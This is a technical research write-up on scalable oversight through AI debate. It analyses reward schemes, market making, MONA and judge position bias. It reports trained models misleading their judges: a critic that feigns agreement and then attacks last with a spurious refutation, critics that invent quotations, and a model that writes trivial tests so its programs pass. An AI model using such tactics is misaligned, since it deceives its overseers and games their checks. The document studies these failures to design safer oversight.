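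The judge always expects that no more switches will turn out to be on, so one statement before the end it gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.95. With speaker-only change rewards, Alice would receive about 1.55 despite losing, and Bob about 1.72 for winning. These swings come from the question rather than from rhetoric, so a better judge would not remove them.

Short-sightedness does have an advantage in this debate. If Alice cared only about the final verdict, she would use her second turn to reveal an irrelevant switch. Bob would then also keep quiet about the other two, and the judge would end at 0.10 without learning about them. Short-sighted debaters reveal all four because each revelation is rewarded immediately.

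Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for unstable debates by measuring how much the result depends on who speaks first. In their model, if the judge's final beliefs under the two speaking orders differ by δ, with best play in both, then some optimal answer is wrong by at least δ/2. A large gap therefore means the debate is probably not tracking the truth, even if the judge sounds certain in each order.

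### Choosing arguments one turn at a time

Two studies from 2024 optimised debaters greedily by selecting arguments rather than by training. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models argue for opposite answers to questions about a short story. The judge could not read the story, unlike the debaters, but a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each of three rounds.

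Khan and colleagues strengthened debaters with best-of-N, which means sampling N candidate statements (mostly 16) and keeping the one that scores highest. To score a candidate, they gave the debate so far plus that candidate to a model with a prompt similar to the judge's, and took the log probability it assigned to the debater's answer. The opponent's statement for that round didn't exist yet, so they used the placeholder "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."

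This makes nearly the same choice as a myopic learner with a level reward, except that the opponent's turn contains no argument, so almost any decent statement wins. In the paper's worked example, the scoring model rated the better of two candidates at 99.98% and the worse one at about 95%. Such scores contain little information about which argument would hold up against a real reply.

Judges still got more answers right as greedy selection made the debaters more persuasive, because selection helped the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong answer. With the strongest debaters, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers. When a single model argued for an assigned answer without an opponent, more optimisation made the judge less accurate.

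Picking the most convincing statement at each turn doesn't have to ruin a debate, at least when both sides do it and a program checks the quotations. But Khan and colleagues didn't compare this with selection that considers later turns, and their debaters didn't learn from the scores. A model trained on such scores could learn to use flourishes that rarely appear among 16 samples.

Khan and colleagues examined why human judges got some debates wrong. In 67% of these debates, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% it had not properly answered its opponent. Scoring candidate arguments against an opponent who makes none could well contribute to the second fault, though the study didn't test this.

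In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) selected arguments more directly, by prompting a model to choose the most persuasive of four candidates. The prompt didn't mention what the opponent might say next or how the debate might end. Like the Khan study, this one covers debates between greedily chosen arguments, and it can't show what a model would learn from per-turn rewards.

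#### Whether the judge gets closer to the truth each round

A reward based on the judge's running opinion would be fairly safe if that opinion moved steadily towards the truth. Khan and colleagues come closest to measuring whether it does, but their two measurements conflict.

Khan and colleagues first ran debates of up to six rounds and compared the judges' accuracy. A weak judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became markedly less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. They took this as a sign that the wrong debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. But they also tracked GPT-4-Turbo's scores for candidate arguments, which rose over the rounds for the correct debater and fell for the incorrect one.

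The scores came from the placeholder set-up, where the opponent is silent, and that may explain the difference. The correct side can look increasingly strong there and still win no more debates once the opponent speaks. The judge's confidence was also unreliable. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its decision just because the two answers had swapped places, while remaining more than 98% sure.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer and a confidence rating before and after each debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns each, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance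 (p = 0.068).

In the report's notation, these readings are b₀ and bₙ. They don't show which turn helped or whether the judge moved away from the truth partway through, but they suggest that a change reward would have different effects with different judges. If a judge ends a debate further from the truth than it began, the changes it reports add up to a reward for misleading it.

#### Training on the shift alone

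Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a listener, with no opponent. The listener was another language model that stayed fixed, and the reward was how far the listener's stance shifted in the persuader's favor from where it started. Training made the persuader significantly more effective, and the skill carried over to other listener models.

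The persuader's reward didn't depend on whether the claim was true, and no second model could reply. This matches the first row of the table of openings, where Alice gets her reward before Bob's reply counts. The result is a reason to take the flourish seriously because it shows that models can learn from this kind of signal, but it doesn't show what they would learn if an opponent later took the gain away.

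#### Scoring a proposal after the reply

Arcadia Alignment describes both 2024 methods as greedy, and its own tree search avoids the placeholder by scoring each solution after real replies. The researchers also ran a version that kept the solutions the judge rated highest without seeing any replies. Comparing the two versions is close to comparing the flourish with the honest step on real tasks.

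The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and weaker open-weight models as judges, on 28 questions that Sonnet got right less than 60% of the time. The questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), miniF2F (mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles).

| Tasks | Selecting on the judge's first opinion | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal as well |
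|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Judge more convinced, fewer correct solutions | Undoes much of the damage | Accuracy rises further |
| Lean proofs | Vulnerable to judge hacking | Reduces the damage | Accuracy falls |
| Visual puzzles | Accuracy up by about 20 points | Little need for protection | Accuracy rises |

On the programming tasks, picking what immediately convinced the judge led to worse programs, while picking what still convinced the judge after a critique led to better ones. The extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Even when the researchers let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate, debate did better on programming and puzzles, though not on the Lean proofs.

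Optimising the critiques or the rebuttals gave no clear benefit. One possible explanation is that the first competent reply usually defeats a rhetorical flourish, so looking one turn ahead matters more than having the best possible opponent. But the null result is weak evidence, because sampling noise would hide small gains and ordinary critiques already brought the proposer close to its ceiling on some tasks. The critics also could not reason privately before responding. They often claimed several flaws that weren't there before finding the real one, and the judge may have stopped believing them by then.

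These experiments don't compare per-turn rewards with final-verdict rewards. In the version without replies, the debate ends after the judge's first opinion, so that opinion is also the final verdict. Selecting among 50 samples for one question also can't show habits that a model would learn across thousands of questions.

### Putting the foresight into the score

To avoid flourishes, we can make the learner look further ahead, or leave it myopic and give it a score that already takes the rest of the debate into account. Suppose the score for each statement is within ε of the verdict that best play would lead to. A learner that picks the highest score then does at most 2ε worse than the best it could have done. In the sorting debate, the flourish is worth 0.2 and the honest step 0.9, so Alice picks the honest step if the score for each is off by less than 0.35. The judge's running opinion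 is off by more than that, by 0.6 on the flourish and 0.45 on the honest step.

A small average error in the score is not enough, because a model tries many statements during training, and training reinforces those with the most inflated scores.

#### Market making

Hubinger (2020) proposed a scheme of this kind in *AI safety via market making*. One model, the forecaster, predicts what a human judge will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, produces an argument, the forecaster predicts again, and they repeat this until the predictions stop changing. Training rewards the forecaster for matching the judge's final opinion and the adversary for how far each argument moves the forecast. After training, the developers keep only the forecaster.

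If the forecaster has learned that the argument from ten thousand tests fails once someone mentions repeated numbers, its forecast hardly changes when the adversary makes that argument. The argument then earns almost no reward, even for an adversary that optimizes only for the current turn. If the argument does change the forecast, the adversary can earn a second reward by refuting it on the next turn, since it has no side to defend.

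Hubinger requires the adversary to be myopic, because a far-sighted one could hand out information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. An older proposal by Katja Grace, to pay a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind, had this problem, and Paul Christiano eventually judged it unworkable for that reason. A myopic adversary should instead put everything that pushes in its chosen direction into one statement. Hubinger also expects myopia within a single step to be easier to verify than myopia within a whole debate, because an inspector only has to detect whether the model plans over several steps at all, not where its planning stops.

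His proposal partly solves the problem of preparatory turns. Each statement comes with a frozen copy of the adversary that made it, and later versions can question that copy. Bob would then not need a separate turn to ask what "works" means. He could ask the copy, get the admission and present the contradiction in a single statement. This only helps when the preparation consists of questions that the copy can answer.

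#### Objections to market making

Several commenters on Hubinger's post doubted that the forecaster would end up with the right foresight. One objection uses a pile with far more coins than the adversary has turns to reveal. The judge estimates the number of heads by counting those shown so far and assuming that half of the remaining coins are heads. The adversary would earn nothing if the forecaster announced the correct total from the start and never changed it. But if the adversary gets into the habit of revealing one random coin per turn, the best forecast is close to the judge's estimate, and each coin moves it by about half a coin. Even an adversary that counts only the present reward does better with this habit.

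Hubinger replied that an adversary with such a habit isn't myopic in his sense, because the habit is rewarded only through its effect on the forecaster's training. Ordinary policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, wouldn't push the adversary towards it. He conceded that this was no guarantee and said he would add a constraint to enforce the right kind of myopia. The commenter still expected training not to settle on the truth. The disagreement matters for any learned score, since the score and the debater shape each other during training. A myopic debater can end up with far-sighted habits if those habits affect how the score is trained.

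Another commenter pointed out that a judge's opinion can stop changing without being right. The adversary might persuade the judge to stop reading, or even to run out of the room, and the forecast would then be perfectly stable. The commenter added that ordinary debate has a similar weakness. Some questions also take longer to settle than the training debates lasted. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the forecaster learns to predict the judge's opinion at that point, which may still be close to a first impression.

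Another objection is that market making can take many more steps than debate. In a debate about the sum of N numbers, one side can claim totals for each half, and the other only has to dispute the half that is wrong. Following the dispute down to two numbers takes about log N steps. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust a claimed subtotal, so the process needs about N steps. Hubinger suggested letting the adversary cite the forecaster's own predictions for the smaller sums. This works if those predictions are already right, but outside arithmetic it's often unclear what the smaller case is, and two wrong predictions could support each other.

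#### Later work on market making

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version with prompted models, in which the same model played both the forecaster and the adversary. Each run stopped after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from the forecaster's first answer by an average of 2.7 points for GPT models, 6.1 for Qwen and 5.0 for Llama. On questions about justice, Qwen models gained 10 points while the other two families lost about one.

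This shows that hearing objections can improve an answer, but it has little bearing on Hubinger's argument. Nobody trained either model, so neither had an incentive to be myopic or otherwise. There was also no separate judge whose final opinion the forecaster had to predict. Gho and colleagues assumed that both models took part in good faith, and they left deceptive adversaries to future work.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) addresses how information is scored, starting with a case in which rewarding the immediate effect discourages a correction. An event has a probability of 0.1. One fact raises this to 0.4, but a second brings it back down to 0.2. By the paper's measure, an informant who knows both facts earns log 0.4 − log 0.1, or about 1.39, for revealing only the first, and log 0.2 − log 0.1, or about 0.69, for revealing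 both. The informant therefore leaves out the second fact.

They propose scoring in hindsight. After each contribution, the evaluator writes down the decision they would make at that point. When nobody has anything more to add, the evaluator uses all the information to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision, and that estimate becomes the reward. To keep contributors from colluding, the process has to admit any newcomer who wants to speak.

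In the sorting debate, this rule ranks the openings correctly. The judge's decision is a probability, scored by its logarithm, and the judge's final opinion serves as the best available estimate of the truth. The flourish moved the judge from 0.5 to 0.8 when the final opinion was 0.2, so its reward is about −0.64. The honest step moved the judge from 0.5 to 0.45 when the final opinion was 0.9, so its reward is about −0.09. Alice now prefers the honest step to the flourish, but she would rather say nothing than make either move. Scoring in hindsight removes the reward for a misleading statement, but it doesn't reward a preparatory one, because the judge's estimate got slightly worse when Alice made it.

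Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, in equilibrium under their rule, the first contributor says something that no later contributor can profitably overturn, and everyone else stays silent. They also give a case where this shuts out the truth. Nobody makes a correct claim because it can be refuted at little cost, while exposing that refutation as wrong costs 100. They hope to show that the loss can never exceed the cost of such a defence, but they haven't proved it.

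#### Far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put the foresight into an overseer's judgment. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At step i, a MONA learner maximises only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where sᵢ is the situation, aᵢ the action, rᴵ the immediate reward and rᴬ the overseer's approval. The approval is an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such a learner has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards beyond what the overseer approves of now.

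MONA is a training method designed to prevent cheating that takes several steps. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests but not for writing thorough ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and then programs that did little more than pass them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but much higher on a hidden set of good ones. A debater could cheat in a similar way by introducing a harmless-looking definition at turn 1 and exploiting it at turn 3, and MONA would remove the incentive to plan this.

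MONA wouldn't remove the flourish. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't stop a single action that wins undeserved approval, such as a chatbot telling users what they already believe, and a flourish is an action of this kind. If the judge's running opinion serves as the approval, Alice still gets her 0.8. To prevent this, the overseer would have to foresee Bob's reply, which is hard for a judge weaker than both debaters, as the comparison with Go suggests.

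If the overseer hears Bob's reply before scoring Alice, the reply can expose an argument that sounded convincing but was weak. However, Alice can then earn approval by steering how the debate continues. MONA does not allow this setup, because it requires that approval not depend on what actually happened after the action. In the MONA experiments, approval based on outcomes could bring back multi-step cheating even though the learner was myopic.

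Preparatory turns fare better. If the overseer understands why Bob wants Alice to define "works", they can rate his question highly even though the judge's opinion moved against him. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a learner could explain its action before the overseer scores it, so Bob could describe his plan privately. They warn that this makes undeserved approval more likely, since Bob can then try to persuade the overseer without Alice there to answer him.

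## Holding back a refutation until the opponent cannot reply

Suppose Bob has found a flaw in Alice's argument and has two turns left, with one of hers in between. He can point out the flaw now, when she can still answer, or save it for the last statement of the debate. If his reward depends on the final verdict, he has a reason to wait, because Alice can't answer the last statement. Some per-turn rewards give him another reason, because a refutation moves the judge further if Alice has won the judge over first. The two motives lead him to delay different refutations, and they call for different remedies.

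### The value of the last word

Say the refutation leaves the judge's belief in Bob's side at 0.9 if it goes unanswered and at 0.3 if Alice answers it. She finds an answer with probability q. If Bob speaks early, he can expect a final verdict of

0.9(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.9 − 0.6q.

If he speaks last, he gets 0.9 whatever q is. Waiting therefore gains him 0.6q, his *last-word advantage*. The next table uses invented values of q for a sound refutation and a spurious one.

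| Refutation | Chance that Alice can answer it | Value if Bob speaks early | Value if Bob speaks last | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Spurious | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The worse the refutation, the more Bob gains by waiting. With a sound refutation, the gain is so small that other considerations can easily outweigh it. If Bob raises it early and Alice answers with an evasion, he can use his last turn to expose the evasion. If he succeeds half the time, waiting gains him only 0.03. He can't do this with a spurious refutation, because Alice's answer to it is correct.

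A sound refutation that arrives late still reaches the judge, so the verdict is correct. A spurious refutation is harmful because Bob can win by saving it for last, when his opponent can no longer reply, even though he would probably lose if he used it early.

Delaying the refutation helps in this example only because Alice cannot reply. The judge finds a refutation equally convincing at either time, so the advantage does not come from a preference for recent statements. The backward induction argument for debate excludes this case by assuming that the judge can assess the last statement unaided. Such a judge would not give a spurious refutation 0.9, even if nobody answered it.

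### Rewards for large swings

Now suppose Alice has no answer to Bob's refutation. It raises the judge's belief in his side to 0.9 whenever he uses it, so having the last word does not improve his final result. If he holds it back at turn 2, Alice uses turn 3 to lower that belief to 0.1.

| Judge's belief in Bob's side | Before turn 2 | After Bob's turn 2 | After Alice's turn 3 | After Bob's turn 4 |
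|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob refutes at once | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bob waits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The final verdict is the same either way, but Bob's total reward for these three turns depends on the rule.

| Rule | Bob refutes at once | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Change, speaker only | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Change, credited and charged | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Level, speaker only | 1.8 | 1.4 |
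| Level, both paid | 2.7 | 1.5 |

With speaker-only change rewards, Bob doubles his reward by waiting. Alice also does better, because she earns 0.4 for her push and would have earned nothing if Bob had spoken first. The judge spends a turn nearly convinced of a claim Bob could already have refuted.

This motive applies even to sound refutations, for which having the last word makes little difference. It can also arise before the end of the debate, because Bob only has to wait until Alice has moved the judge's opinion away from his side. He could do this several times in a long debate if he had enough refutations.

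Subtracting each debater's gain from the other's reward removes this motive for delay. Bob then loses 0.4 when Alice moves the judge against him, so the 0.8 he gains from the refutation leaves him with a total of only 0.4. He still benefits from having the last word, however, because his total now depends on the final verdict, and a spurious refutation gets him a better verdict when Alice can't reply.

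Level rewards give Bob a reason to speak early, since the judge believes in him less on every turn he waits. But the advantage of having the last word can be larger. For example, with speaker-only level rewards and the spurious refutation that Alice can answer with probability 0.8, Bob can expect 0.9 + 0.42 = 1.32 if he uses it at once and 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.40 if he waits, so he waits.

A myopic learner does not delay a refutation under any per-turn rule. At turn 2, refuting earns Bob 0.4 and silence earns him 0 if the rule rewards changes, or 0.9 and 0.5 if it rewards levels. He ignores the reward he could collect at turn 4. Short-sightedness made the flourish attractive in the sorting debate, but here it prevents the delay. It doesn't make the last turn safer, because a myopic Bob still uses whatever convinces the judge most on that turn, which may be a spurious refutation.

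Looking one turn ahead can discourage both the flourish and the delay. Suppose the training code credits each statement with the change it causes plus the change that the opponent's next reply causes. Alice then gets a negative total for the flourish, as in the earlier example. Bob gets 0.4 for refuting at once and −0.4 for staying silent, because Alice's push counts against him and his later recovery doesn't count. The last statement would still have no reply, and this method wouldn't reward questions that help only on the speaker's next turn.

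### A critic that agreed first and attacked last

The clearest example of delay in trained debaters comes from the experiment by Wells and colleagues, and it arose under a final-verdict reward.

In the experiment, a proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic responds, and a judge decides whether the solution is valid. There are two versions, and the critic speaks last in both. In the two-turn version, the judge decides straight after the critique. In the four-turn version, the proposer writes a rebuttal and the critic responds once more before the judge decides.

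Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played both roles, writing at most 768 tokens (a few hundred words) for each piece of text. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, in one set of runs and Qwen itself in another. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems, and the training code compared each debater's reward with the average for the same role on the same problem.

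For comparison, Wells and colleagues also trained two proposers without a critic. They rewarded one for convincing the judge, which they expected to set a floor, and the other for answering correctly, which they expected to set a ceiling.

| | Weaker judge (Llama) | Judge equal to the debaters (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of solutions on new problems | Rose in all runs, with debate between the floor and the ceiling | Rose in all runs, with no clear difference between them |
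| Judge's verdicts in the four-turn version | Much less accurate after about 50 steps | Less accurate, but more gradually |
| Main error | Rejecting correct solutions | Rejecting correct solutions |

The runs with the Qwen judge probably stayed close together because that judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

Wells and colleagues traced the wrongful rejections to harsh critiques in which the critic kept repeating, in emotional language, that the solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to agree in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its final turn. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab strategy.

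This is what the last-word calculation predicts for spurious refutations. If the critic had attacked a correct solution straight away, the proposer could have used its rebuttal to show that the objection was empty. By agreeing, the critic left the proposer with nothing to rebut. Rewards for swings can't explain the behaviour, because the reward depended on the judge's verdict on the debate, not on changes of opinion along the way. So a designer who sees the same pattern in a system with per-turn rewards can't assume that those rewards caused it.

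Wells and colleagues blame the critic's incentives, which always reward a rejection and never honesty, and the fact that the critic speaks last. The incentives are enough to explain its harshness, which doesn't require any delay. Only the feigned agreement points specifically to speaking last, but it may also help because the judge finds a critic that appears to change its mind more credible than one that objected from the start. A version of the game in which the proposer speaks last would help separate these explanations, but Wells and colleagues did not report one.

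Wells and colleagues suggest that the proposer kept improving because it still had a reason to give its best solution, even though the judge would probably reject it. If so, a developer who only wants good solutions could tolerate some dishonest criticism, but not indefinitely, because a judge who rejected everything would give correct and incorrect solutions the same reward.

Kenton and colleagues also gave the critic the last word in their two-turn experiments. Their ordinary judge's accuracy held up when critiques had a word limit. But when they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice could have exposed an invented quotation in one sentence, but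 she had no turn left. Adding a rebuttal helped with the weakened judge but not with the ordinary one.

The size of the last-word advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on the judge, though the two studies also differ in other ways. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in the Wells experiment had largely mastered its problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning so tightly. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' own study had only one speech per debate, so it could not agree first and attack later.

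### What prediction markets add

Economists and computer scientists have studied when people reveal what they know in prediction markets, where traders bet on a future event. A company might use one to estimate whether a product will launch on time. In a market that uses a *market scoring rule*, a mechanism due to the economist Robin Hanson, there is a public probability for each outcome, and traders take turns changing it. Once the real outcome is known, a trader who moved its probability from r to r′ receives, in the logarithmic version,

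log r′ − log r.

A trader who moves the probability the wrong way loses money. The rule resembles a speaker-only change reward, because traders gain or lose only from their own moves. Unlike that reward, it uses the real outcome to decide whether a move was an improvement.

A myopic trader does best under this rule by moving the probability to what they believe. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) found in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that whether this also holds for traders who look ahead depends on how the traders' information is related.

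In one example, customers try to predict whether a manufacturer used good or bad materials. Each customer knows only whether their own item broke in the first month, which has a probability of 0.01 with good materials and 0.1 with bad ones. The observations are independent given the quality of the materials. The only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly and immediately.

In the other example, voters predict an election and each knows only their own vote. The votes are independent and together decide the result. Honest trading is then no longer an equilibrium. Traders may hold back or *bluff*, betting against their own information to mislead others and profiting later by correcting the price. If trading never has to stop, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

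*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a more general account. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the others, and complements if each is worth more. With substitutes (in a suitably strict sense), traders reveal what they know as early as they can in every equilibrium. With complements, they delay as long as they can.

In a simple case, Alice trades first, Bob second and Alice third. Bob trades only once, so he has no reason to hide his information. Alice can work it out from his trade, and on her last turn she moves the probability to the value that their combined information supports. The final probability is therefore the same whatever she does on her first turn, so the combined profit is fixed, and she does best by leaving Bob as little of it as possible.

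The next table gives expected profits in bits, using base-2 logarithms. In the first row, two witnesses report on something that is equally likely to be true or false. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In the second row, the question is whether exactly one of two switches is on. Each trader sees one switch, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off.

| Information | Alice's and Bob's profits if Alice reveals hers first | Alice's and Bob's profits if Alice waits |
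|---|---|---|
| Two witnesses (substitutes) | 0.28 and 0.18 | 0.18 and 0.28 |
| Two switches (complements) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) states that, with two traders, Alice reveals her information at stage 1 if it is a substitute for Bob's and at stage 3 if it is a complement. Witness reports are substitutes because a second witness adds less than the first, so Alice wants to go first. Switches are complements if the traders are predicting whether the number switched on is odd. Knowing the position of only one switch doesn't help them predict this, so whoever reveals the second collects the whole profit.

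Refutations look more like complements. In the sorting debate, the absence of repeated numbers in the test lists would have meant little to the judge until Alice cited the tests. The market results therefore suggest that delay can occur even when everyone reasons perfectly and payments depend on the truth. A gullible judge makes the problem worse but isn't its only cause.

Competition can discourage traders from holding back information. Chen and colleagues note that if all traders have the same information, they race to use it first. Two copies of a model in self-play may also have much the same information, but they wouldn't race to use it in a debate with fixed sides. Alice has no incentive to point out the flaw in her own argument, so Bob can save his refutation without risking that she will use it first.

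#### Markets settle on the real outcome

A market differs from a debate in one important way, because the true outcome eventually becomes known. In the earlier debate, Alice lowers the judge's belief in Bob's side from 0.5 to 0.1, and Bob then raises it to 0.9. Suppose these are market probabilities and Bob's side turns out to be right.

| | Alice's reward for her push | Bob's reward for his correction |
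|---|---|---|
| Market scoring rule (natural logarithm) | −1.61 | +2.20 |
| Speaker-only change reward | +0.4 | +0.8 |

In the market, Bob would still like Alice to go first, because correcting the probability from 0.5 would have earned him only 0.59. But Alice loses money by misleading the market, so she does it only if she expects to win back more later. In the debate, she gets a reward for misleading the judge and never loses it.

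This is also why the result about honest myopic traders doesn't carry over to debaters. Unlike a myopic trader, which tries to get as close to the truth as possible, a myopic debater tries to move the judge as close as possible to its own side. A designer can't just score debates by the true answer, because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can easily check.

Chen and colleagues propose paying less for later trades. They prove that this discount makes the market probability approach the fully informed one at an exponential rate, even when traders would otherwise bluff. A debate designer could shrink speaker-only change rewards by a factor γ per turn. Bob would then compare 0.4 now with 0.8γ² two turns later, so he would wait unless γ was below about 0.71. A discount that steep would also make early impressions count for more than later ones, which encourages flourishes. Subtracting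 each change from the opponent's reward removes the reward for swings without this side effect.

### Judges that favour one position

A judge may also favour the last speaker simply for speaking last. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) found this bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study used debates between people on a public website, chosen so that each side won equally often and spoke last equally often. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the side in favour of the motion in 61% of debates when that side spoke last, and in 33% when the other side did.

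Those models are now old, and more recent judges don't all favour the same position. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 judge set-ups the facts of court cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, along with an argument for each party. They then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Three set-ups significantly favoured the party that came first, five favoured the party that came second, and twelve showed no significant preference.

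Reversing the order still changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict most often but chose the first party 51% of the time overall, so a judge can be very sensitive to order without favouring either position on average. Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency, but almost all the set-ups gave much steadier verdicts when Suttle and Lillis asked the same question repeatedly without any arguments.

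Outside debate, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first-placed answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69% of comparisons. It was generally smaller for larger models and for models that reason before answering. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders, without allowing ties. The judges chose the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, in 24% to 53% of pairs.

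Speaking first can be an advantage too. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied groups of models that speak in turn and settle on a majority answer. When a strong model spoke before two weaker ones rather than after them, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. The groups had no separate judge, so the result applies less to a contest between two debaters.

Together, these results don't support a general rule that judges favour the last speaker. Even if they all agreed, they wouldn't show how large the last-word advantage is, because swapping finished texts gives debaters no chance to exploit an opponent's inability to reply. In the first example, Bob gains 0.48 by saving his spurious refutation, even though the judge has no position bias. Kovařík and Carey's check comes closer to measuring the advantage because it compares debates with best play under each speaking order, so the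 debaters can adapt to who speaks last.

Position bias is another problem for per-turn rewards, because the latest statement is normally at the end of the transcript when the program asks for the judge's opinion. If a judge adds 0.05 to the side that has just spoken and the arguments make no difference, the readings alternate between 0.55 and 0.45. With speaker-only change rewards, every turn after the first earns 0.10 regardless of what the speaker argues. If the program also subtracts each change from the opponent's reward, these amounts cancel and only the final 0.05 remains.

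### Rules that limit the last word

Wells and colleagues suggest having both debaters write their final statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. This gives both sides the same opportunity, but the final statements still go unanswered. Bob can still save his spurious refutation for the final round, and Alice can now do the same. Her best defense against his is to guess what he will say and reply in advance.

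Presenting the statements together may at least make the judge less likely to accept whatever came last. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then showed each model a conflicting argument. The models adopted the conflicting answer 56% of the time when it came as a user's reply, but only 44% when they had to choose between both answers side by side. GPT-4o mini was the only model that didn't follow this pattern. GPT-4.1 abandoned correct first answers 23.5% of the time after a reply and 13.4% of the time when comparing the two. But these models were reconsidering their own answers under pressure from a user, and a debate judge usually has no earlier answer to defend.

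The judge has to read even simultaneous statements in some order. The program can run the judge on both orders and average the results, which cancels a consistent preference for the first or second statement.

#### An extra reply

If Alice had a turn after Bob's final statement, he would have no reason to hold back his refutation, because she could answer it whenever he made it. But she would then have the last word, and could answer a sound refutation with a falsehood that Bob would have exposed if he had another turn. If this raised her chance of a successful answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the sound refutation's value to Bob would fall from 0.84 to 0.66.

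Another way to avoid a guaranteed last word is to let the debate continue until one debater has nothing more to say, as in the holiday example. Any new argument can then get a reply. But debates may become long, and training is simpler with a fixed number of turns.

A designer could instead stop debates at random. If the debate ends before Bob's last turn with probability p, and the judge stays at 0.5 without his refutation, waiting is worth 0.9 − 0.4p to him. With a sound refutation, he speaks early once p is above 0.15. With a spurious one, he always prefers to wait, because speaking early is worth only 0.42, less than the 0.5 he gets by saying nothing. Random stopping would therefore lead Bob to give sound refutations earlier, but it would prevent spurious ones only when the debate ended before his last turn.

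#### No new arguments at the end

Another approach, borrowed from competitive debating, is to ban new evidence in rebuttals. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in a detective story, using a format inspired by competitions such as Public Forum and Lincoln-Douglas. Each side first presents the facts, then makes its arguments, and finally gives a rebuttal. Rebuttals may still reinterpret evidence already presented. The second side has the last word, but it can only use evidence that its opponent has had a chance to discuss. All the debates in the study followed this format, so the results don't show how much the rule reduces the advantage of speaking last.

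A ban on all new arguments would be too strict for AI debate. If Alice makes a new claim at turn 3, Bob must be able to refute it at turn 4. A better rule would let a final statement respond to anything raised since the speaker's previous turn and have the judge ignore objections the speaker could have made earlier.

This rule works well in the first example if the judge enforces it perfectly. A late refutation then has no effect, so waiting leaves Bob at 0.5. He uses the sound refutation early, which gives him 0.84, and never uses the spurious one, because using it early would give him only 0.42.

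The judge may fail to notice that an argument is late, however. If this happens with probability m, a late refutation is worth 0.5 + 0.4m. Bob still uses a sound refutation early unless m is above 0.85. But any lapse at all makes it worth his while to try a late spurious refutation, because if the judge catches him he is no worse off than if he had said nothing. To deter him, the designer has to subtract a penalty c whenever the judge catches him, with

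c > 0.4m / (1 − m).

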